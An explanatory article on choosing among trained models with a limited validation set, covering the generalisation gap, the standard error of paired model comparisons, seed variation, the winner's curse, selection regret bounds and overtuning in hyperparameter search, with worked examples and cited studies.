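# Choosing among trained models with a limited validation set: noise, regularisation and estimates of the generalisation gap

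## What a validation loss is used for

Model selection means choosing which of several models trained for the same task to use. The usual method is to set part of the data aside before training, measure each model's average error on that part, and keep the model with the smallest error. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) traces this method to Larson, who pointed out in 1931 that people mostly apply a regression equation to data other than the data used to fit it. The method is very general because it needs only a trained model and a way to score its predictions. But the average error on the set-aside data is an estimate of how a model will do later, and when there is little of that data, chance can decide which model is chosen.

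### The losses and the gap

A loss is a number that scores one prediction, with lower being better. For a yes-or-no question, it can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for a quantity, it is often the squared error. The choice of loss should reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs 3,000,000 Danish kroner, the value of the house, and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for a visit from the fire brigade.

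The population is all the examples on which someone means to use the model, such as all the email a spam filter will receive. Most results about held-out data assume independent sampling, meaning that every example comes from this population and drawing one doesn't affect which others are drawn. This assumption fails if ten scans of one patient are treated as scans of ten patients, or if the population changes between collecting the data and using the model.

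The training loss is a model's average loss on the data it was trained on. The validation loss is its average loss on data withheld from training and used to choose among models. The test loss is its expected loss on new data from the population. It can only be estimated, using a test set of further examples kept back until the end.

The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss, so by definition

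test loss = training loss + generalisation gap.

The identity is true by definition, but it is useful because it splits the unknown test loss into the training loss, which anyone can compute, and the gap, which must be estimated or controlled. It also helps people avoid the common mistake of rejecting a model as overfitted because its gap is large. Suppose one model has a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.30, and another has a training loss of 0.45 and a gap of 0.05. The first model is better despite its larger gap, because its test loss is 0.40 and the second's is 0.50. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, course notes from the University of Edinburgh, describes people who turned down the model with the best validation loss for this reason and calls the decision misguided.

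### Why the training loss is too low

The extreme case is a method that stores its training examples and gives each new case the label of the most similar stored example. Each training example is its own closest match, so the training loss is zero (as long as no two identical examples have different labels), whatever the test loss.

Less extreme methods partly do the same thing. Shalizi (2019), in *Evaluating Statistical Models*, writes the average loss of any fixed set of parameters on a sample as its test loss plus a sampling error, which is positive for some parameters and negative for others. Training minimises the sum, so it selects partly for low test loss and partly for negative sampling error. In one of Shalizi's simulations the true relation is a line through the origin with slope 5, and 20 noisy points give a fitted slope of 4.37. The fitted line has a lower loss than the true line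 on those 20 points because it was chosen to minimise that loss. On new data its expected squared error is about 1.13, against 1.00 for the true line.

Flexible models are more likely to fit their training data well by chance. Shalizi also drew 20 points around a parabola, fitted polynomials of every degree from 0 to 9, and scored all ten on 20,000 fresh points. The training loss fell with each added degree, but on the fresh points the parabola did best and the higher degrees did much worse. Choosing by training loss would have selected the ninth-degree curve.

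### What holding data out repairs

Validation examples play no part in training the model. Seldin points out that replacing one of them with a new example from the population would therefore leave the trained model unchanged. This makes validation examples interchangeable with future examples for evaluating that model. The validation loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over all the validation sets one might have drawn equals the test loss.

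An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. With a single held-out example and a right-or-wrong loss, the validation loss is unbiased, but it can only be 0 or 1, so it is nearly useless.

The argument also requires the model to be fixed in advance. Once someone has compared several models on the validation data and kept the best, the swap no longer works, because a different example might have produced a different winner. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bull's-eye by accident. The winning model's validation loss is therefore too low on average, for the same reason that a training loss is, although each model's validation loss was an unbiased estimate before the choice.

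A test set becomes a validation set when it is used to choose between models. In another of Seldin's examples, someone evaluates a nearest-neighbour method on the test set, dislikes the result, trains a neural network, finds that it scores better on the same test set, and adopts it. An unbiased estimate of the network's performance would then require fresh data.

### Estimating one model, ordering several

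The validation loss estimates how good a model is, but choosing among models requires only their order. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, note that researchers first held out data only to estimate the accuracy of a single method, and that the idea of using held-out data to select models arose only around 1973.

Validation losses can be poor estimates of test loss and still rank models correctly. If a faulty scoring script adds 0.3 to every model's loss, each figure is badly wrong but the order doesn't change. Losses that are all correct to within 0.01 are excellent estimates, but they cannot reliably order two models whose test losses differ by 0.002.

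Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, shows the first pattern in a less artificial setting. Cross-validation means splitting the data into parts, holding out each in turn, and averaging the held-out losses. Wager simulated 1,600 examples with ten input variables, only two of which affected the outcome, and fitted two standard methods built from decision trees, a regression forest and gradient boosting. He repeated this 1,000 times with newly simulated data. The forest was clearly more accurate on new data, but the histograms of the two methods' cross-validated losses over the 1,000 runs were almost indistinguishable.

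Within each run, however, the difference between the two losses consistently favoured the forest. This is because most of the error in a cross-validated loss comes from randomness in the outcomes that no model could predict. A sample with unusually erratic outcomes raises the loss of both methods, and subtracting one loss from the other removes the shared error. Wager proves a version of this for large samples. For a broad class of methods, the cross-validated loss is a less accurate estimate of a method's test loss than the loss of the best possible predictor, which is the same for every method. But the probability that cross-validation picks the better of two methods goes to one as the data grow.

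The proof covers two methods whose accuracies stay clearly different as the sample grows. Choosing between methods with similar accuracy is harder. Lei describes a choice between a good simple model and a slightly overfitted version of it, where the probability that ordinary cross-validation picks the overfitted one does not shrink to zero however much data there is. The overfitted model predicts nearly as well, so the mistake does little harm if the goal is prediction, but more if the goal is to learn which variables matter.

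The method that best estimates loss is therefore not necessarily the best one for choosing a model. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, argue that selection does not require an unbiased estimate. A method that makes a similar error on most models can choose better than one that is right on average but varies widely from sample to sample. Arlot and Celisse make a narrower version of this point, that selection depends on getting the sign of the difference in loss right for models near the best one. They cite a 1992 study by Breiman and Spector in which holding out one example at a time gave the best loss estimates, but holding out a tenth of the data at a time chose better models.

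### Selection regret

A candidate is any trained model that could be chosen. Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, count as separate candidates if the choice includes them. *GeNeX* (2026), a paper on overfitting to validation data, points out that training several networks and keeping the best checkpoint of each uses the validation data once per checkpoint. Five networks checked after each of 30 passes through the training data make 150 candidates.

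Selection regret is the test loss of the chosen candidate minus the test loss of the best candidate. If three candidates have test losses of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.55, choosing the second gives a regret of 0.01 and choosing the third gives a regret of 0.15. A procedure that often confuses the first two may therefore be adequate, while one that occasionally picks the third may not be. Regret is relative to the available candidates, so it can be zero even when all of them are poor.

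Since test losses are unknown, nobody can compute the regret of their own choice. Researchers can estimate it in benchmarks, where they hold test labels that the selection procedure never sees. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for an AI agent that enters past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. The agent writes and trains many candidate solutions, and the one that scores best on held-out data is submitted. After 24 hours of search, the submitted solution ranked about 4 percentile points below the one with the best test score, where percentile rank is roughly the percentage of leaderboard entries beaten. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) found a larger loss for an earlier agent, though on another scale. Choosing by test score would have raised the share of its runs winning a medal by 9 to 13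 percentage points. Both figures probably overstate the regret a little, because the solution with the best test score is chosen and graded on the same scores, and so benefits from some luck.

Part of the earlier loss came from how the agents scored candidates. They split the data themselves and reported their own results, so different candidates could be scored on different validation examples, and the shared randomness that cancels in Wager's comparison no longer cancelled. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues scored every candidate on one fixed set, the final result at 24 hours improved by 13.0 points of percentile rank. Their protocol also hid the labels from the agents and prevented faulty self-scoring, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the common examples alone.

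### Twenty candidates and 1,000 held-out examples

Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled examples, sampled independently from the population it cares about. It holds out 1,000 at random and trains 20 candidate models on the other 9,000. The candidates differ in their settings, including the amount of regularisation. Regularisation is any change to training that limits how closely a model fits the training data. The standard example is weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero, so that a weight stays large only if this improves the fit enough to offset the pull.

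The team scores all 20 candidates on the same 1,000 examples and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss, which leaves out any penalty added during training. Some examples are harder than others, so each candidate's loss varies from example to example, with a standard deviation of 1.

This ordinary procedure has three drawbacks. The first is noise in the comparison. An average over 1,000 examples that scatter this much is not exact, and if the candidates are close together, the error can put them in the wrong order, which results in selection regret.

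Validation also takes data away from training. Every candidate was trained on 9,000 of the 10,000 available examples, and would probably have been somewhat better if trained on all of them. Holding out more examples would make the comparison more precise but the models worse. There is no standard proportion to hold out. The Edinburgh notes mention the familiar split of 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, but add that no fixed set of percentages has a real justification.

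A team that trains 20 models and keeps only one discards 19, including some that may be nearly as good as the one it keeps and wrong on different examples. Piironen and Vehtari simulated a problem with 100 input variables, of which 15 mattered, and compared ten ways of selecting a smaller model. On average, none of them found a model that predicted better than a weighted average over the possible models.

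## How noisy a comparison between two models is

The team's choice between two models depends on how far chance can move the difference between their validation losses on the 1,000 held-out examples. This is usually much less than chance can move either loss alone.

### From one loss to a difference

Write σ for the standard deviation of a model's loss from one example to the next, and m for the number of validation examples. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of m losses has variance mσ². Dividing that sum by m to get the average divides the variance by m², which leaves σ²/m. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the validation loss and the test loss:

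standard error of a validation loss = σ/√m.

With σ = 1 and m = 1,000 this is 0.032. Halving it takes four times as many examples.

Now score two models on the same examples. If their errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of √2 × 0.032, or 0.045. But a blurred photograph or a wrong label raises the loss of both models. Let r be the correlation between the two models' losses across examples, and suppose both models have the same σ. On one example the difference then has variance σ² + σ² − 2rσ², which equals 2(1−r)σ². Averaging over m examples gives

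standard error of the difference = σ√(2(1−r)/m).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a version of the same formula for language models that allows the two models to have different standard errors.

We can treat each loss as the sum of a part common to both models, with variance rσ², and a part specific to that model, with variance (1−r)σ². Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the common part and leaves only the model-specific noise, which is the part of the error in a validation loss that differs between candidates and so can change their order.

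Suppose r is 0.9 for the team's candidates. The model-specific noise in each validation loss then has a standard deviation of 0.010, and the difference between two losses has a standard error of 0.014. If one candidate's test loss is lower by 0.01, that advantage is about 0.7 standard errors, and the better candidate has the lower validation loss about 76% of the time. A wrong choice raises the test loss by 0.01, so the average selection regret for this pair is about 0.0024. To choose correctly 97.5% of the time, the team would need the advantage to equal 1.96 standard errors, which means holding out about 7,700 of its 10,000 examples.

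The correlation matters as much as the amount of data:

| Correlation r | Standard error of the difference, 1,000 examples | Chance of ranking a 0.01 advantage correctly | Examples needed for 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 59% | 76,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.032 | 62% | 38,400 |
| 0.9 | 0.014 | 76% | 7,700 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 99% | 770 |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models on questions marked right or wrong. On most sets of questions, the standard error of the difference was about the same as that of a single model's score, which corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.5. The correlation is no higher partly because language models sample their answers, so each model's results vary between runs, and two models don't share that randomness. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ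 by 11 percentage points to pass a conventional significance test that ignores the pairing, and by 8 points with a paired test. Averaging over repeated answers as well reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

Candidates that differ only in their settings and give one fixed prediction per example should agree more than that, so 0.9 is plausible for the team. But the team can compute r from its own validation losses instead of assuming it.

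### What cancels in cross-validation

The same cancellation made Wager's cross-validated comparisons reliable, and his proof identifies the part that cancels. He works with squared loss and measures each fitted model against the best possible predictor, the true average outcome for each input. Expanding the square splits a method's cross-validated loss into three terms:

cross-validated loss = average squared error of the best possible predictor + 2 × cross-term + average squared distance between the fitted model and the best possible predictor.

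The first term depends only on the data, so it is the same for every method. With n examples, its random error is of order 1/√n. The last term measures how much worse the method is than the best predictor, which is the quantity that matters for choosing a method. The cross-term multiplies the unpredictable part of each outcome by the model's error on that example. It averages to zero because the model was not trained on those outcomes.

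Wager assumes that the typical distance between the fitted model and the best predictor shrinks as n^−γ, with γ between 1/4 and 1/2. The last term then shrinks as n^−2γ, faster than 1/√n, and the cross-term shrinks faster still, as n^−(0.5+γ). With 10,000 examples, γ = 0.3 and all constants set to one, the random error in the first term is about 0.01, the last term is about 0.004 and the cross-term is about 0.0006. For a single method, the noise in the first term is therefore larger than the last term, which is the quantity of interest. Subtracting one method's loss from another's removes the first term exactly and leaves a difference on the scale of 0.004 with much smaller noise.

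The result needs independent examples from one population and outcomes whose noise has bounded variance. One of the two methods must also either approach the best predictor at a faster rate or stay better by a constant factor. The upper limit on γ matters in practice because a regression of the correct form with a fixed number of coefficients has γ = 1/2. In that case the cross-term shrinks no faster than the difference being measured, so chance still affects the comparison however much data there is. Lei's choice between a good simple model and a slightly overfitted one is an example.

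Even when a comparison ranks two models correctly, the size of a small difference between them can be hard to state with confidence. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, studied the Lasso, a form of linear regression whose penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Cross-validation gave accurate confidence intervals for the test loss of one Lasso fit. But its intervals for the difference in test loss between two fits with slightly different penalties were far too narrow, and more data did not help in simulations with up to 100,000 examples.

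The usual interval accounts for noise from the choice of scored examples but treats noise from refitting on slightly different training data as negligible. This is reasonable for a single fit. When two nearly identical fits are compared, however, the scoring noise almost cancels, and the refitting noise does not shrink fast enough to ignore. Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients smoothly without setting any to zero, did not show this problem. The team's comparison is also unaffected, because the team scores fixed models on one held-out set and refits nothing.

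### Loss or target metric

The formula for the difference works for any score that is an average over examples, such as accuracy. In that case, only the examples that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right affect the difference. If these make up 6% of 1,000 examples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 percentage points.

F1 scores a class by combining the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Macro-F1 averages these scores over classes with equal weight, so a single prediction in a class with ten validation examples can move it much more than one in a class with a thousand. There is no simple formula for its standard error, so the usual method is the bootstrap, which draws many new validation sets at random from the existing one, with repeats, and recomputes the difference between the two models'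 scores each time.

People usually train classifiers on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer), because accuracy changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can raise a model's validation loss even while its accuracy improves. Loss and accuracy can therefore favour different candidates.

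Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, tested which score is better for choosing among the checkpoints of a training run. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 passes through the data, and ResNet-50, a standard image network, on two sets of photographs. They trained with cross-entropy or one of two alternative losses, PolyLoss and C-Loss. Separately, they varied the score used to choose a checkpoint, which was one of the same three losses or the target metric. The target metric was accuracy, macro-F1 or the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is calculated from all the counts of right and wrong predictions.

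They also used the validation score in two ways. The first was to train to the end and use the score only to rank the checkpoints. The second was early stopping, which also ended training once the score had failed to improve for 20 passes. For each run they computed the shortfall, the percentage by which the chosen checkpoint's test result fell below the best test result of any checkpoint in the full run. The table gives the 95th percentile of the shortfall for networks trained with cross-entropy.

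| Target | Full run, chosen by cross-entropy | Full run, chosen by target metric | Early stopping by cross-entropy | Early stopping by target metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tabular | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Macro-F1, tabular | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Accuracy, images | 18.3% | 1.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% |
| Macro-F1, images | 21.0% | 2.1% | 21.0% | 2.1% |

The target metric was usually the best choice for ranking finished checkpoints, or close to it. C-Loss did about as well in many settings, even for networks trained on another loss. This may be because it limits how much any one example can add to the loss, so confident mistakes cannot dominate it as they can dominate cross-entropy. Matching the validation loss to the training loss brought no consistent benefit.

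Early stopping changed the ranking. On the tabular data, stopping by the target metric often did worse than stopping by a loss. In the worst image setting (networks trained with C-Loss, macro-F1 as the target), the 95th-percentile shortfall from using the target metric rose from 3.7% to 97.2%. A likely cause is that the stopping rule counts a tie as no improvement, and a metric that moves in jumps can stay level for 20 passes while the network is still improving.

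Apicella and colleagues did not vary the size of the validation set, so we can't tell from their results whether the metric keeps its advantage when validation data are scarce. Their smallest tabular datasets left about 135 examples for validation. As with the Kaggle agents, the best result in hindsight is partly due to luck, but every score is measured against that same result, so this doesn't affect the comparison between scores. The team in the example has 20 finished candidates, so the evidence favours ranking them by the measure the team will care about in use.

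### Variation from random seeds

The calculations so far treat the two models as fixed. Training a neural network also depends on a random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so the same settings with a new seed give a different model. This adds noise when the team wants to know which settings are better, for instance because it plans to retrain the winner, but not when it is choosing between two finished models, because a model keeps any advantage in test loss that came from a lucky seed. With more validation data, the team can measure each finished model more precisely, but it still doesn't learn how another run would have turned out.

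Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, measured the noise from the training seed and from the limited size of the validation set. They trained a language model with 50 million parameters five times with different seeds and scored each run on 204,800 held-out sequences of text. The validation loss had a standard deviation of about 0.0027 across seeds. The limited validation set accounted for only about 0.0006, so a larger one would have barely reduced the variation. With higher learning rates (larger weight updates) or smaller batches (fewer examples per update), the variation between seeds was up to three times larger.

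In one experiment that repeated a whole grid of settings with four seeds, the best batch size switched between 32 and 64. Fitting a smooth curved surface to all the losses in the grid and taking its lowest point cut the standard deviation of the chosen batch size from about 18 to about 7.

Suppose the test loss of each of the team's candidates varied across training seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005. A setting that is better by 0.01 on average would then win a comparison of single runs about 74% of the time, down from the earlier 76%. Unlimited validation data would raise this only to 92%, because the seed variation would remain. Raising it further would require several runs of each setting.

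The variation can be much larger in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These seed counts are rough because they are based on a standard deviation estimated from three runs, one of which was an outlier.

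Seeds don't always matter this much. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), three runs on separately sampled training data gave validation losses with standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.0032. The best batch size had a loss about 0.02 lower than the next best and ranked first all three times.

The effect of the seed may partly cancel when both settings share it, as example difficulty does, but the evidence is mixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the baseline's average score varied by 0.5 points over three seeds, while the gain from the new method, measured within each seed, varied by only 0.2. Three seeds are too few to be sure. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter model for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial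 weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Fixing one source removed very little of the variation, so any small difference between two runs may be enough to make their results diverge.

Teams that cannot repeat training runs can use a single run as a guide to the noise between runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that the spread of scores over the last few checkpoints of one run correlated strongly with the variation from new initial weights (R² of 0.82) and from a new data order (R² of 0.86).

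### Testing whether two models are distinguishable

For two finished models and one held-out set, the test takes a few lines of code.

1. Before looking at any results, fix the score and the smallest difference that would matter in use.
2. Score both models on the same examples, and subtract one model's loss from the other's on each example.
3. Compute the mean of these differences and their standard deviation, and divide the standard deviation by √m to get the standard error. There is no need to estimate r, because the differences already reflect it. If examples come in groups, such as several scans of one patient, add up the deviations from the mean within each group, square the group totals, sum them, take the square root and divide by m. This can matter a great deal: on one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard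 error of a single model's score.
4. Take the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If this interval excludes zero, the models are distinguishable. If it includes zero but no difference large enough to matter, treat them as equal. Otherwise the data cannot settle the question.
5. If the question is about settings, train each setting with several seeds and judge the difference by its spread across runs.

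The team's interval in step 4 extends 0.028 either side of the mean, so a true advantage of 0.01 will usually go undetected. Detecting it in 80% of attempts would take about 15,700 examples, twice the 7,700 needed to rank the two models correctly 97.5% of the time, because the measured difference must be statistically significant, not just in the right direction. A team that has to choose anyway should take the model with the lower validation loss, since it is more likely to be the better one.

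The popular t-tests for cross-validated scores have no guarantee of correctness, according to *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020), which supplies tests that do. Those tests rely on the stability that fails for the Lasso comparisons. For such cases, Bayle and colleagues suggest computing a 97.5% interval for each method separately. The lower limit for the difference is the first method's lower end minus the second's upper end, and the upper limit is the first's upper end minus the second's lower end. The resulting 95% interval is safe but often very wide, because it ignores the correlation that makes paired comparison precise.

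The procedure also assumes a single comparison. Twenty candidates make 190 pairs, and some will look distinguishable by chance unless the analysis corrects for the number of pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) makes this correction.

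## What is lost by picking the lowest of many validation losses

The team has 20 candidates. The one with the lowest validation loss is probably better than average, but it has probably also been lucky, because a favourable error on the 1,000 held-out examples makes a candidate more likely to have the lowest loss.

### The winner's curse

Economists call this effect the winner's curse. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated that value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

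Suppose the team's 20 candidates all have the same test loss. Their validation losses differ only through model-specific noise, whose standard deviation, s, is 0.01 when the correlation between candidates is 0.9. The lowest of M independent normal errors is on average κ standard deviations below zero, where κ is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The selected model's validation loss is therefore on average about 0.019 below its test loss with 20 candidates and 0.025 below with 100. The shared noise averages to zero, so it does not change these figures.

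The selection regret in this case is zero because every candidate is equally good. However, the team would report a gain of 0.019 from tuning that had achieved nothing.

### A bound on the regret

When the test losses differ, the regret has an upper limit that holds whatever they are. Leave out the shared noise, and write e for the model-specific error in a candidate's validation loss. If the team chose candidate c when candidate b was really the best, then c had the lower validation loss:

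test loss of c + e(c) ≤ test loss of b + e(b).

The regret is therefore at most e(b) − e(c). The error e(b) averages zero, because the validation data have no influence on which candidate is really best. The error e(c) cannot be lower than the lowest of all M errors, which on average is no more than s√(2 ln M) below zero. Since s = σ√((1−r)/m),

expected selection regret ≤ σ√(2(1−r) ln M / m).

For the team, this is 0.024. Lecture slides by Abu-Mostafa give a bound of the same form, √(ln M / m), on how far the selected model's test loss can exceed its validation loss.

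The number of candidates affects the bound much less than the number of validation examples does, because it appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 20 candidates to 400 raises the team's bound from 0.024 to 0.035, while cutting the validation set to a quarter of its size doubles the bound. The actual regret is usually well below the bound, because only a candidate close to the best can be picked by luck, and picking it adds little loss.

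### Selection efficiency

Estimating the average regret requires an assumption about how much the candidates differ. Suppose their test losses are normally distributed with standard deviation t, and the model-specific noise is normal with standard deviation s. Picking the truly best candidate would give a test loss κt below the candidates' average. The gain from picking by validation loss alone takes four steps to work out.

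1. The validation losses have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), so the lowest is on average κ√(t² + s²) below the mean.
2. Part of that lead is luck. For normal quantities, the real part is on average t²/(t² + s²) of the lead.
3. Multiplying the two gives the true gain, κt²/√(t² + s²).
4. Dividing by the perfect chooser's gain, κt, gives

selection efficiency = t/√(t² + s²).

The number of candidates cancels out. Hu and Tang (2026) derive the same split between real lead and luck in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They note that animal breeders have long used it, as the breeder's equation, to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

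If t and s are both 0.01, the team's validation losses have a standard deviation of 0.014, and the lowest is about 0.026 below the average. Half of that difference comes from a lower test loss and half from noise. The team therefore gains 0.013 out of a possible 0.019, an efficiency of 71%, and the winner's validation loss is 0.013 below its test loss. The next table keeps the noise at 0.01 and the number of candidates at 20, and varies the spread of the test losses.

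| Spread of test losses, t | Gain of a perfect chooser | Gain obtained | Selection efficiency | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0037 | 0.0007 | 20% | 0.0030 |
| 0.005 | 0.0093 | 0.0042 | 45% | 0.0052 |
| 0.01 | 0.0187 | 0.0132 | 71% | 0.0055 |
| 0.03 | 0.0560 | 0.0531 | 95% | 0.0029 |

The same 1,000 examples are almost useless for choosing among the candidates in the first row but nearly as good as perfect knowledge in the last. Judging whether a validation set is large enough therefore requires knowing how much the candidates differ. Low efficiency also doesn't always mean high regret. In the first row the team loses 80% of the possible gain, but that gain was small. The average regret is highest when the spread is about 0.8 times the noise, where it is still only about 0.0056.

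The team can estimate the spread, t, from its own results by subtracting s² from the variance of the 20 validation losses and taking the square root. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.014 and s is 0.010, t is about 0.010. Hu and Tang checked this reasoning on a language model that rewrote its own instructions, four versions at a time. They chose the best version on a small set of questions, then measured its lead over the average version on other questions. Across nine settings, the share of the lead that remained on the other questions differed from the normal formula's prediction by 0.064 on average. When they replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of the rewrites' effects, the difference fell to 0.034.

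The normal formula was too optimistic where a few rewrites were disastrous. Such failures widen the spread without making the good candidates easier to rank, so the team should exclude runs that clearly failed before estimating t.

In this model, trying more candidates helps despite the noise. With 100 candidates instead of 20, the average regret rises from 0.0055 to 0.0073, but the gain obtained also rises, from 0.013 to 0.018. This assumes the extra candidates are as good on average, and as precisely measured, as the first 20.

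### Searches that end worse than they were

A search that adjusts its settings step by step can break that condition. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier called kernel ridge regression on an artificial problem with two input variables. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 examples and, on each, adjusted the settings to minimise the four-fold cross-validation error. The average cross-validation error fell at every step, but the average error on new data fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

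The classifier did not cause the problem, since with 4,096 training examples and settings tuned on the true error, it misclassified 12.50% of cases, close to the best possible rate of 12.38%. Early steps in the search probably improved the true error too much for noise to hide, while steps near the best settings changed it so little that the search followed the quirks of the 64 examples instead. Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as a lack of bias. On real datasets, they found that the damage from following such quirks was often as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

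Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens in practice. They follow the leader of a search, meaning the candidate with the lowest validation loss so far, and define three quantities:

- Overtuning is the leader's test loss minus the lowest test loss of any leader up to that point.
- Meta-overfitting is the leader's test loss minus its validation loss.
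- Test regret is the leader's test loss minus the lowest test loss of any candidate tried, which is the same as selection regret.

Suppose that four successive leaders in a search have validation losses of 0.45, 0.41, 0.38 and 0.37, and test losses of 0.50, 0.44, 0.40 and 0.42. The final leader's test loss is 0.05 above its validation loss, which is the meta-overfitting, and 0.02 above the best test loss of an earlier leader, which is the overtuning. If the search also tried a candidate with a test loss of 0.39 that never led, the regret is 0.03. Overtuning cannot occur without meta-overfitting, but meta-overfitting is often harmless. For example, when all candidates are equally good, the winner's validation loss is too low, but no earlier leader was better.

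To compare overtuning across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement in test loss that any leader achieved over the first candidate. In the example this is 0.02 divided by 0.10, or 0.2, so the search lost a fifth of its progress. They call a value above 1 severe, because the final model is then worse than the first one tried.

They applied these measures to published records from seven studies: FCNet, LCBench, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo, PD1 and an experiment on reshuffled validation splits. All seven tried settings at random or from a fixed grid and recorded a separate test score. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, 70% lost less than a tenth of their progress, and about 10% showed severe overtuning. These rates varied widely between studies. FCNet had almost no overtuning, while in TabRepo and the reshuffling experiment more than half of the searches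 showed some and more than 15% showed severe overtuning.

These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which no leader improved on the first candidate by more than 0.001, because dividing by such a small improvement gives meaningless values. Some of the excluded searches may have started with the best candidate and moved away from it, so the percentages do not measure how common overtuning is among all searches.

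Schneider and colleagues also used the reshuffling experiment to separate the causes. The experiment covered ten binary classification problems, with 500 random settings per search and 14,400 searches in all. The table converts their regression estimates into multipliers relative to a reference case of 500 examples, a single 80/20 split, accuracy as the score, and Elastic Net, a penalised linear model.

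| Change from the reference case | Odds of any overtuning | Relative size when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| Log loss (cross-entropy) as the score | × 1.25 | × 0.46 |
| ROC AUC as the score | × 2.06 | × 0.80 |
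| Neural network | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | × 5.0 | × 14.8 |

More data and more thorough cross-validation make overtuning rarer and smaller. Searches that scored models by log loss or ROC AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) overtuned more often than searches that used accuracy, but by less when they did.

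Flexible learners did worse than the linear model, although the largest multipliers may exaggerate the difference. When a learner gains little from tuning, even a small setback is a large share of that gain. In absolute terms, CatBoost added 0.007 to the final test regret and the neural network added 0.012.

Schneider and colleagues also tested two versions of Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide which settings to try next. The two versions overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by about a quarter less when they did. One also ended with a test regret 0.002 lower than random search.

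### Why heavy reuse often does little harm

Other studies found little damage from using the same held-out data many times. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, used to score submissions during the competition, and a private part, used for the final ranking. Overfitting to the public part would have made competitors' public scores better than their private ones.

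In 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the public and private scores mostly agreed, even though the busiest competition received about 35,000 submissions. The differences were larger among the top 10% of submissions, but typically below one percentage point. Five competitions had larger average gaps. Four of these had very few test examples, or examples from only seven people, and in the fifth the public and private parts came from different populations. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

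More recent results are similar. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation regret and test regret fell together over searches of up to 200 settings, with only small gaps between them. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of tuning directly on the test set. For each of 40 pairs of benchmark and network design, they tried 30 settings and compared the one that did best on validation data with the one that did best on test data. The setting chosen on test data had a test accuracy 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points higher, but in 35 of the 40 cases the difference was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs.

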